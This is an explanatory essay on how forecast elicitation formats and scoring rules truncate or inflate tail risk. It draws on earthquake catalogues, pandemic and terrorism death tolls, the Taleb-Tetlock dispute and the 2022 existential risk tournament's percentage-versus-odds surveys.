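# How Elicitation Formats Truncate Tail Risk in AI-Assisted Catastrophe Forecasting

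## Forecast tails and the formats used to report them

Catastrophe forecasting means assigning probabilities to rare and very harmful events, such as pandemics, financial crashes, great earthquakes and, in recent years, disasters involving artificial intelligence. Forecasters include specialists answering surveys, amateurs competing in tournaments and, now, language models. An elicitation format is the form in which they are asked to state their beliefs. A survey may ask for a single percentage, a forecasting website may ask forecasters to divide 100% among several ranges, and a risk analyst may ask for low, middle and high estimates and then draw a curve through them. A format usually can't record everything a forecaster believes about an uncertain quantity, and it often leaves out beliefs about outcomes far worse than the forecaster expects.

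Suppose a forecaster is thinking about the most costly AI incident of the coming year and how many dollars of damage it will do. She has no single number in mind. For any level of damage, though, she could say how likely the incident is to exceed it, and her answers might run like this (the figures are invented):

| Damage | Probability that the incident exceeds it |
|---|---|
| $3 million | 50% |
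| $50 million | 15% |
| $200 million | 5% |
| $1 billion | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 0.01% |

The right-hand column lists exceedance probabilities. Plotted against damage, they form an exceedance curve, which starts near 100% and falls toward zero. Subtracting one from another gives the chance of damage within a range. For example, the chance of damage between $200 million and $1 billion is 5% minus 1%, or 4%. Reading the curve from probability to damage gives quantiles. Her median, or 50th percentile, is $3 million, and her 95th percentile is $200 million, because she gives a 5% chance of damage above that amount. The tail is the part of the curve that covers rare, extreme outcomes. No rule fixes where it begins, but the 95th percentile is a convenient starting point here.

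### Thin and heavy tails

From $200 million upward her curve follows a simple pattern: ten times the damage is ten times less likely. This is a case of a Pareto tail, in which

P(X > x) = P(X > L) × (L/x)^α

for every x above some level L. The power α is the tail index. Hers is 1, and a larger α means a steeper fall. On a graph where each step along either axis multiplies by ten, a Pareto tail is a straight line with slope −α.

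Every Pareto tail is heavy, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. In a thin tail, this probability falls at least exponentially fast, so each additional $100 million, for example, multiplies it by the same fraction or a smaller one. The difference is small near the middle of a distribution but enormous further out. Every curve in the next table gives the loss a 1% chance of exceeding L.

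| Curve | Chance of exceeding 2L | Chance of exceeding 10L | Average loss, given that it exceeds L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, centred on zero | 0.00016% | effectively never | 1.15 L |
| Exponential | 0.01% | 10⁻¹⁸ % | 1.22 L |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.125% | 0.001% | 1.5 L |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% | infinite |

Under the normal curve, L lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre and 10L lies 23.3, so the probability of a loss exceeding 10L is around 10⁻¹¹⁹. Under the Pareto curve with α = 1, that probability is one in a thousand. No real loss can grow without end, so the infinite average in the last row is a reason for caution about extrapolating the curve. It also reflects how much very rare, very large events dominate the total.

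*Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak, 2025) studied recorded losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union from 1980 to 2023. The top 5% of losses made up 64% of the total. The bottom 75% made up only 7%, so a forecast could have described those losses perfectly and still left out nearly all of the damage.

### What extreme value theory settles

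Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations. Its central result for tails plays a part much like that of the central limit theorem for averages. Choose a high threshold u and look only at the cases that exceed it. As u rises, the distribution of the excess y, the amount by which a case passes u, approaches a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

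The scale σ sets the units, and the shape ξ determines the type of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and far out behaves like a Pareto tail with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the distribution gives zero probability to anything above u + σ/|ξ|. The forecaster's own tail fits the formula exactly with u and σ both at $200 million and ξ = 1. The lognormal curve, which is common in risk models, is heavy-tailed because it falls more slowly than any exponential, but its ξ is still 0 because it falls faster than any Pareto curve.

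Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that the great majority of familiar distributions meet the result's condition. The result therefore greatly narrows the possible shapes of a tail, but someone still has to estimate ξ from evidence in the tail itself.

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, point out that no theorem establishes how high the threshold must be for the approximation to hold, and that a good estimate needs plenty of data above it. They give the example of an insurer pricing a contract that pays out on Danish fire losses above 50 million kroner. Of the 2,156 recorded losses above one million kroner, only seven exceed 50 million. Lam and Mottet then make much weaker assumptions, taking the distribution as fully known up to a threshold and requiring only that the density beyond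 it be convex, with no bumps. For any bounded quantity, the worst case consistent with those conditions is a tail that is either extremely light or extremely heavy. Even perfect knowledge of the body of a distribution therefore leaves the tail almost completely undetermined. The same holds for a forecaster's beliefs, so even a careful description of the likely outcomes gives her audience almost no information about the extreme ones.

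### One earthquake catalogue, several curves

Seismologists have far more data than anyone forecasting AI disasters, and they still run into this problem. Pisarenko and Sornette, in *Characterization of the Frequency of Extreme Events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, analysed shallow earthquakes recorded worldwide between 1977 and 2000. They measured size by seismic moment, which grows about 32-fold with each whole step of magnitude. For 4,985 earthquakes in subduction zones, where one plate slides under another, they estimated ξ at about 1.5, which makes α about two-thirds. An α below 1 implies an infinite average release of energy, which is impossible on a finite Earth, so the curve has to bend downward somewhere. Pisarenko and Sornette found the bend near magnitude 7.8, with only 17 earthquakes beyond it.

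They then fitted three families of curve to the tail: a generalized Pareto curve with a break at the bend, a Weibull curve and a gamma curve. All three fit the data closely, and they saw no grounds for preferring any of them. Choosing a family in advance still left a lot of uncertainty. With a Pareto tail fitted to the 17 largest events, the 90% confidence interval for its shape was so wide that the exceedance probability at the largest earthquake in the sample differed 14-fold between the interval's two ends, even without extrapolating beyond the data.

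The results of a later test can be used to calculate how far such curves diverge beyond the data. In *Deviation from power law of the global seismic moment distribution*, Serra and Corral (2015) fitted three curves to 6,150 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 5.75, from 1977 to October 2013. One was a plain power law, which is a Pareto tail. The other two, the "tapered" law and the truncated gamma, follow a power law for most of the range and then drop exponentially. The three curves fit nearly equally well. Their log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each curve makes the observed data, were within 1.8 of one another. The fitted formulas also agree well inside the catalogue, where they imply about 30, 29 and 26 earthquakes above magnitude 8 over the period.

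For earthquakes above magnitude 9.5 the same formulas imply:

- one in about 43 years under the power law
- one in about 8,000 years under the truncated gamma
- one in roughly 40,000 years under the tapered law

These are best-fit values with wide errors, and the gap between the extremes is still close to a thousandfold. Magnitude 9.5 is plausible because the largest earthquake on record was that size. *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (Corral and Serra, 2019) mentions that this earthquake falls outside the catalogue used here.

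Single earthquakes changed the results of Serra and Corral's tests. With data up to 2004, the tests rejected the plain power law against both the tapered law and the truncated gamma. After the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, the tapered law no longer fit better than the power law. After the Tohoku earthquake of 2011, the truncated gamma no longer fit clearly better either, though Serra and Corral still favoured it. In their 2019 paper, they put the tapered law's "corner magnitude", roughly the size at which the exponential drop sets in, anywhere from 8.6 to 10.2, a 250-fold range in seismic moment.

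Forecasters of AI catastrophes have no catalogue of thousands of comparable events, so their estimate of the tail comes mostly from judgement. If the format doesn't collect that judgement, an analyst who fits a curve afterwards has no better way to recover it than the seismologists had.

### The main formats

The simplest format is a threshold question, a yes-or-no question about whether an outcome will exceed one stated level. For example, a forecaster might give a 1% probability that an AI incident will cause more than $1 billion of damage next year. Her answer reports one point on her probability curve exactly, but leaves out her probabilities for other levels of damage.

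In a binned format she divides 100% among preset ranges. With limits at $50 million, $200 million and $1 billion, she would enter 85%, 10%, 4% and 1%. The last bin, "over $1 billion", is open-ended and gives the same information about the tail as the threshold question did. *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich, 2023) reports that a forecast could have 131 bins in the influenza contests run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The bins were a tenth of a percentage point wide up to 13%, and the last bin covered everything higher. If a design closes the last bin instead, forecasters cannot assign any probability to outcomes beyond its limit.

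In a quantile format, the designer fixes the probabilities and the forecaster supplies the values. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of academic teams in the United States, chose this format in 2020. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that case and death counts varied so much between places and weeks that a sensible set of bins was hard to design under time pressure. Teams gave 23 quantiles, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. The values had no upper limit, which is an advantage over bins, but Wadsworth and colleagues stress that nothing is known about the distribution beyond the outermost quantile. Bracher and colleagues calculated that, with more than 50 states and territories to forecast, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one result a week fall outside its widest interval.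 They considered asking for more extreme quantiles but doubted that forecasters would be comfortable giving them.

Expert surveys rarely ask for 23 numbers. They usually ask for three and fit a curve to them. Suppose the forecaster gives a 5th percentile of $45,000, a median of $3 million and a 95th percentile of $200 million. A lognormal curve fits all three almost perfectly, so nobody could tell from those answers that it understates her probabilities far into the tail. The curve puts the chance of exceeding $1 billion at 1.1%, very near her own 1%. But it puts the chance of exceeding $100 billion at 0.002%, where she believes 0.01%, and at $1 trillion its probability is about one-thirtieth of hers.

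### Scoring the answers

Once the outcome is known, a score measures how good the forecast was. Designers prefer a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they truly believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the main ones. For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 1% scores 0.0001 if nothing happens and 0.9801 if the event occurs.

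The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends this to a quantity such as damage in dollars. Take every possible threshold x, treat "is the outcome at or below x?" as a yes-or-no question, compute the Brier score, and add up the results over all x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The score has the same units as the outcome. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the absolute difference between that number and the actual outcome.

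The logarithmic score, the main alternative to the Brier score, depends only on the probability the forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another forecasting platform, uses the logarithmic score.

### Where tail information goes missing

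Information about the tail can be lost in at least six places between the forecaster's curve and the number a reader sees.

- The response scale may have no place for it. A slider that moves in whole percentages cannot record 0.1%.
- People round, even in a blank box. A belief of 0.1% may go down as 0% or as 1%.
- Range limits may cut it off, as a closed top bin or a stated maximum does.
- An analyst may fit a curve whose tail differs from the forecaster's. Some curves end altogether, such as the PERT curve, which risk analysts draw from a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum.
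- Pooling, which combines several forecasters' answers into one, may thin it out. Two people who agree on 1% at L, one with α = 1 and the other with α = 3, hold 0.1% and 0.001% at 10L. The arithmetic mean of those is about 0.05% and the geometric mean is 0.01%. A median over a larger panel can drop a lone pessimist entirely.
- Scoring may give forecasters little reason to get the tail right. The Brier score weights all probability levels equally, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out, so saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% costs no more on average than saying 49.1% when the truth is 50%.

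Some of these steps distort the probability of a loss and others discard information about its severity, so the remedies differ. Rounding 0.1% down to zero makes the probability of passing the level wrong. The 1% answer to the threshold question at $1 billion is correct, but it is the same whether the forecaster pictures damage of $1.1 billion or $100 billion. Given that same 1%, an insurer who agrees to cover all damage between $1 billion and $100 billion has an expected payout of about $46 million if the tail is Pareto with α = 1, about $5 million if α is 3, and about $1.5 million under the normal curve. Pacifici and colleagues found a similar spread for European climate losses. They estimated with 95% probability that a loss at least as bad as the worst 1% of past events would be between roughly €5 billion and €37 billion.

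A format can also inflate a tail. Rounding 0.1% up to 1% multiplies it by ten. Bins can inflate a tail through partition dependence, the tendency of stated probabilities to drift toward an equal share for each category offered. With four bins, if the probabilities move one-tenth of the way toward 25% each, 1% in the top bin becomes 3.4%. Curve fitting can inflate a tail far more. Suppose a second forecaster has a thin, exponential tail, with a median of $46 million and a 95th percentile that is also $200 million. She gives damage above $1 billion about one chance in 3.2 million. A lognormal curve fitted to the same two percentiles gives it one chance in 3,600, almost 900 times her figure.

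## The dispute over pandemic forecasts and single probabilities

A correct answer to a threshold question does not show how bad an outcome will be once it passes the threshold. Nassim Nicholas Taleb and Philip Tetlock were on opposite sides of a long and fairly bad-tempered argument in the *International Journal of Forecasting* about whether this gap makes probability forecasts useless for catastrophes. Taleb is a former options trader who writes about extreme risks. Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania whose forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records on geopolitical questions.

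Taleb and Tetlock had earlier written a paper together, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They distinguished "binaries", which are predictions or bets with a yes-or-no result, from "vanilla" exposures, where the loss varies with the size of the event. They argued that most real exposures are vanilla, that binaries capture them poorly, and that people often confuse the two. Each side later cited the paper to support its position.

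COVID-19 restarted the argument. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) wrote *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* partly in answer to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his co-authors, who had criticised the failure of early COVID-19 forecasts. They argued that the forecasters and the critics were both wrong, because a single number can't usefully describe a heavy-tailed quantity. When α is low, an average of past data becomes reliable very slowly. With α around 1.13, they note, it takes 10¹⁴ observations to make the average as reliable as 30 observations would for a normal curve. With α at 1 or below, there is no finite average to estimate, and they call such quantities "simply not forecastable".

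They accepted that exceedance probabilities can be forecast, but considered them "essentially useless for risk management purposes". In a footnote, they called superforecasting a "masquerade" that assessed tails through sports-like tournaments when it should have used extreme value theory.

### Average size beyond a threshold

The mathematics behind this is short. Let P(x) be the probability that a loss exceeds x, and let K be the threshold in the question. The expected loss from outcomes beyond K, counting smaller outcomes as zero, is

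G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term is the probability of passing the threshold times the loss at the threshold. The second covers the loss beyond the threshold, and a single stated probability gives no information about it. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) use this split to explain why they think forecasters confuse P(K) with G(K).

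In a Pareto tail P(x) equals P(K) × (K/x)^α, and for α above 1 the second term works out at K × P(K)/(α − 1). Dividing G(K) by P(K) then gives the average size of the outcomes that pass the threshold:

average beyond K = K × α/(α − 1)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that a new epidemic will kill more than one million people.

| α | Average beyond K | Average deaths if the epidemic passes one million | Contribution to expected deaths at 1% |
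|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 K | 1.5 million | 15,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 K | 3 million | 30,000 |
| 1.1 | 11 K | 11 million | 110,000 |
| 1 or less | no finite average | no finite average | no finite average |

Her 1% is compatible with every row. In a thin tail, the problem fades as the threshold K rises, because the average outcome beyond K approaches K (Taleb, 2019, *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*).

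Taleb also gives a case in which probability and expected loss move in opposite directions. When the spread σ of a lognormal distribution rises from 1 to 3 and its mean stays constant, the chance of an outcome above the mean falls from 31% to 7%, but the average size of those outcomes rises from 2.2 to 14 times the mean. Someone who saw only the probability would think the risk had shrunk.

### Evidence from pandemics

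How much this matters depends on how heavy the tails of real catastrophes are. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, place pandemics in the bottom row of the table. They collected 72 epidemics that killed more than 1,000 people each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, then months old. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They fitted a generalized Pareto curve to the epidemics above about 200,000 deaths, roughly a third of the list, and estimated its shape ξ at 1.62, which makes α about 0.62.

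No disease can kill more people than are alive, and Cirillo and Taleb handled this limit by stretching the scale. With L as the smallest toll considered and H as the world population of 7.7 billion, they replaced each toll Y with

Z = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L))

For tolls far below H, Y and Z are nearly the same. The Black Death's 137.5 million, for example, becomes 138.7 million. As Y approaches the whole population, Z goes to infinity, so a curve without an upper limit is legitimate for Z. They fitted such a curve, converted the result back to deaths, and obtained a finite average of 20.1 million for epidemics above the 200,000 threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. This average depends on the cap H. With ξ at 1.62, doubling H in their formula raises the average by about 30% without any change in the historical data.

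The tail estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.52, which gives a rough 90% interval for α of 0.4 to 1.3, and Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could yield a finite average. They also checked their data by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20% and, separately, by dropping up to seven epidemics, repeating each check 10,000 times. The results consistently indicated an infinite average.

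Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, objected that such checks can't correct for epidemics missing from the list. The list contains only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, and omits at least ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Corral also fitted Pareto tails to the same 72 events from different starting points. α was 0.34 when the tail started at 33,000 deaths, 0.45 at 360,000, and above 1 at the highest starting points. A lognormal curve produces this kind of rise, and when Corral simulated lognormal data, he couldn't distinguish them from the real record with any of the methods Cirillo and Taleb had used.

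He then asked how many people an epidemic should eventually kill, given that it has already killed one million. The 18 historical cases average 21 million. The lognormal curve gives 109 million, and the Pareto curve gives no finite answer.

A lognormal tail is still heavy, and 109 million is still a high figure, so the record supports the claim that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed. It doesn't establish an α below 1, and Taleb and colleagues were more confident than these data allow when they wrote in 2023 that the value for pandemics is "well below 1".

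### Evidence from terrorist attacks

Taleb treats the probability of passing a threshold as the easy part of the problem, and wrote in 2019 that binary forecasts are "not particularly prone to model error". Research on terrorism gives reason to doubt this when the threshold lies well beyond the data.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to estimate how likely such a series was to include at least one attack as large as that of 11 September 2001 in New York, which killed 2,749 people. They removed that attack, leaving a largest toll of about 500, and fitted several curves to the attacks that killed roughly ten people or more. Their power law has a published density exponent of 2.4, which gives a tail index of 1.4. For any threshold K, attacks that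 killed more than K people would therefore kill 3.5K on average.

Several statisticians published comments in the same journal, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Reich and Porter (2013) reran the analysis with a generalized Pareto curve and a different starting point for the tail.

| Analysis | Tail model | Chance of at least one attack that large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
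|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Woodard | Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Power law from 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Stretched exponential from 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Clauset and Woodard | Lognormal from 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |
| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto from 10 deaths | 9% | 3–18% |
| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto from 50 deaths | 1% | 0–7% |
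| Reich and Porter | Generalized Pareto from 100 deaths | about 0 | 0–0.2% |

Clauset and Woodard concluded from their own four estimates that the September 11 attack was not a statistical outlier. Reich and Porter concluded that it was. They doubted that all 853 attacks with more than ten deaths were comparable to September 11, but limiting the data to attacks that killed more than 100 people leaves only 33, which is very little to fit. They also found that their own estimates were much more sensitive to the starting point than the power-law estimates were. Schoenberg (2013) suggested that a tapered Pareto curve, which seismologists use for earthquakes, might also make the attack an outlier.

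The stated intervals don't fully capture the uncertainty either. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) applied Clauset and Woodard's method to simulated data with known probabilities. In two of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

The table shows an ordinary exceedance probability, at a threshold about five and a half times the largest remaining toll, yet the estimates still range from about a third to nearly zero. Extreme value theory, which Taleb and colleagues recommended over tournaments in 2020, does not resolve the disagreement either. Reich and Porter followed a standard version of it and got estimates ranging from 9% to almost zero.

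### Whether the two programmes are complementary

In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that they had never set out to assess tails. The US intelligence community had sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the question writers chose events they considered 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and control groups.

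Their case for complementarity comes from signal detection theory, which studies the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms. Better forecasters can catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms, and policymakers then decide how many false alarms to accept. Taleb's precaution amounts to accepting a great many. In their illustration, a government that wants to catch 84% of real threats would have false alarms on 50% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 67% with ordinary forecasters.

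This advantage is less impressive for rare events. If only one candidate threat in a thousand is real, those rates imply roughly 600 false alarms for every real threat superforecasters catch, and 800 for every one the others catch. These figures also assume that forecasters keep their skill at such odds. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, but say nobody knows how quickly.

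A later commentary from Tetlock's group, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), gives some evidence on more serious questions. Experts on nuclear proliferation did better than non-experts at every trade-off between hits and false alarms, over all the forecast periods. Experts had no such consistent lead on changes to national borders. Neither result is evidence about whether forecasters can judge severity.

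Tetlock and colleagues argue more convincingly that precaution needs probabilities too. They say that without a way to dismiss implausible dangers, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and colleagues had tried to prevent this by limiting their precaution to systemic risks that multiply, as contagion does. That rule sorts risks by type, but it can't determine how to divide spending between contagious diseases or whether a particular story about runaway harm is credible. To decide either, someone has to judge how likely the harms are, even if they never write down a number.

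The 2023 reply by Taleb and colleagues rejected complementarity altogether and said that the 2013 paper had argued the exact opposite. Being good at predicting P(K), they wrote, "provides no information on" G(K). Their own formula contradicts so strong a statement. In a Pareto tail with α above 1,

G(K) = P(K) × K × α/(α − 1)

so for any given α the expected loss is proportional to the probability. The more useful question is which factor is more uncertain. Taleb and colleagues asked whether it would make any practical difference to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. That change raises the expected loss by 13%, while a fall in α from 1.5 to 1.1 nearly quadruples it. But Tetlock and colleagues had a different example, a president who raises his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings. This multiplies the expected loss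 by ten, more than the change in α does.

The 2023 reply also contains a new result about errors in probability estimates. In a Pareto tail, the level exceeded with probability P is K = L × P^(−1/α), where L is a constant. If P is uncertain and could be arbitrarily close to zero, the average of K can be infinite even when the error in P is small. Halving P multiplies K by 1.26 if α is 3, and by about 3 if α is 0.62. This is mainly a problem for quantile formats, which require the forecaster to supply the level. In a threshold question, the level is given, so the error affects only the probability.

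### What several threshold questions would add

Taleb observes that replicating an open-ended exposure exactly would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. A useful approximation takes far fewer. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses from influenza, uses the fact that expected severity equals the area under the exceedance curve. Each additional threshold question fixes another point on that curve.

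For the forecaster of AI damage, insurance covering all damage between $1 billion and $100 billion had an expected payout of about $46 million. The table shows how closely an insurer could estimate that payout from her answers alone, starting with her 1% probability at $1 billion.

| Thresholds at which she answers | Range for the expected payout |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0 to $990 million |
| $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion | $18 million to $180 million |
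| $1 billion, $3 billion, $10 billion, $30 billion, $100 billion | $27 million to $87 million |

Five answers narrow a nearly useless range to about a factor of three, with no assumption about the shape of the curve, but they put no limit on damage above $100 billion. On her curve, every further tenfold step would add another $23 million to the expected payout, without end, so the analyst still needs either a natural maximum or an assumption about the rest of the tail. World population provides a maximum for deaths, but there is no obvious equivalent for dollars.

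Forecasts at a series of thresholds also give an estimate of α, but it is sensitive to small errors. Probabilities of 1% at $1 billion and 0.1% at $10 billion imply an α of 1. If the second probability should have been 0.2%, α would be 0.7 and the average would be infinite. If it should have been 0.05%, α would be 1.3 and the average would be finite. Several threshold questions can therefore answer the objection about severity up to the highest threshold, if forecasters can tell 0.05% from 0.2%. Tetlock and colleagues accept that assessing the tail would require full probability distributions and different scores, such as the logarithmic score.

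### Extinction as a yes-or-no outcome

Taleb's mathematics also shows that one probability is enough only when the loss is the same for every outcome beyond the threshold. Human extinction meets this condition almost perfectly. Extinction doesn't vary in size, so the expected loss is its probability times whatever value someone places on the loss, and the objection about missing severity doesn't apply.

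It applies less strongly to a question about whether a disaster will kill at least a tenth of humanity, since the average toll beyond that threshold can't be more than ten times the threshold, but it applies in full to questions about a "war" or a "collapse" of no stated size. Taleb and colleagues point out that a war can have 200 casualties or a million.

The probability of extinction is itself hard to estimate because the only data come from much smaller disasters. The terrorism estimates diverged widely even though they required far less extrapolation. When survival is at stake, Taleb and colleagues would not wait for a better estimate, but ask for evidence that an activity is harmless before it goes ahead. Tetlock preferred to test whether people can estimate such probabilities, and the 2022 reply mentions that he and two colleagues were starting to study how well superforecasters and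 specialists do so for existential risks.

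## Percentages and odds in the 2022 existential risk tournament

A probability of extinction is useful only if people can state it reliably. Tetlock's research team collected such probabilities from specialists and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organisers also surveyed the same members of the public twice. When they changed the form of the question, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

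### How the tournament worked

The tournament's 169 forecasters were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They estimated the chances, by 2030, 2050 and 2100, of human extinction and of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, describes its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Forecasters first answered alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Forecasters had to explain their numbers at every stage, and wrote about five million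 words.

Teammates voted on the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. Accuracy was harder to reward on long-run questions, because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades. The organisers instead rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. This encourages care, but it can't correct a distortion that everyone shares. If everyone else rounds 0.2% up to 1%, the best prediction of their answers is 1%.

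The median expert ended with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster with 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2023), in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The medians for particular causes were lower:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
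| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

These figures changed little over months of argument. The AI experts had started at 6% for extinction caused by AI, and the superforecasters at 0.5%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views.

For extinction caused by AI by 2030, the median superforecaster gave 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the median AI expert gave 0.02%, both far below 1%. A percentage format allows such small answers if it accepts decimals and the forecaster thinks of using them.

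### The two public surveys

The institute also asked 912 college graduates the same extinction questions, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. Their median was 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) also found a US median of 5% for extinction this century, so the 5% result was not peculiar to one sample.

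The institute then went back to people from the same sample with a different form of question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, among them:

- 1 in 2, the chance that a fair coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000, the lifetime chance of dying from lightning
- 1 in 10 million, the chance that a random newborn becomes US president

Respondents then estimated each risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in a value for X. The median was 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

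The first of these is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the second is 600,000 times lower than 2%. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to fewer than 300. A government weighing the cost of AI safety measures would reach opposite conclusions from the two surveys. Unless the examples changed people's minds, at least one of the two medians for total extinction must be more than 860 times (the square root of 750,000) higher or lower than what the typical respondent believed.

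The second median was probably too low. The total risk of extinction can't be smaller than the risk from natural causes, which both groups in the tournament put at about 0.004%, or roughly 1 in 23,000. The public's second answer for all causes is about 650 times lower than that. Forecasters also have the most evidence about natural risks, because there is a long record of asteroid impacts. This doesn't make 5% correct, but it does mean that the odds format can't be treated as revealing a truth that the percentage format hid.

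### Two changes at once

The second survey changed the scale and added examples, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A full experiment would have filled all four cells of this table:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 5% | not tested |
| 1 in X | not tested | 1 in 15 million |

The order of the surveys may have mattered too. Someone who had answered 5% and then saw the same question beside a list of very rare events could easily have taken the list as a hint that 5% was too high.

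Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the switch to odds or the examples of rare events had the larger effect. One argued that it was the switch to odds, because people mostly see percentages in contexts such as elections, where the numbers run from about 5% to 95%, and odds in contexts such as lotteries, where one in a million is normal. Another expected the examples to matter more and proposed testing this with two groups. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with death by lightning at 0.0003%, and the other would get odds with only familiar events, such as a die landing on five.

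Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team repeated the survey with the rarest events removed from the list of examples, and that several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. They may have had no idea how to judge such a probability, or they may have meant only that the risk was as small as anything listed. In either case, "1 in 10 million" was their way of saying "extremely unlikely", and the number they gave depended on which examples the researchers chose.

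The same can happen with percentages. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was optimistic about the risk of extinction from AI. When pressed for a number, she said something like 15%. Karger thinks someone who says she isn't very worried and then gives 15% may be badly calibrated for rare events, however well informed she is.

Examples can also push answers up. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate more than 14-fold to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure, which Karger said was around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's answer to one question, but it shows why Karger hopes that a good set of examples will make people more accurate. Death by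 lightning is a helpful guide to death by bee sting because both are rare accidents with similar victims, but it has no such connection with extinction caused by AI.

### Whether experts would have moved

The Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters when Karger was interviewed in 2024. One of its staff, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, said the size of the shift among the public had surprised the team. The staff member expected a smaller shift among the tournament's forecasters, because most of the experts already held considered views on these risks and so were less likely to be influenced by the wording, and because superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

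The critic who had raised the problem agreed with the staff member that superforecasters and experts were less affected than the public, but did not find this reassuring. The staff member's claim would hold even if switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. The estimated chance of extinction from AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for AI experts. Even a tenfold drop would reduce the experts' estimate from 3% to 0.3%.

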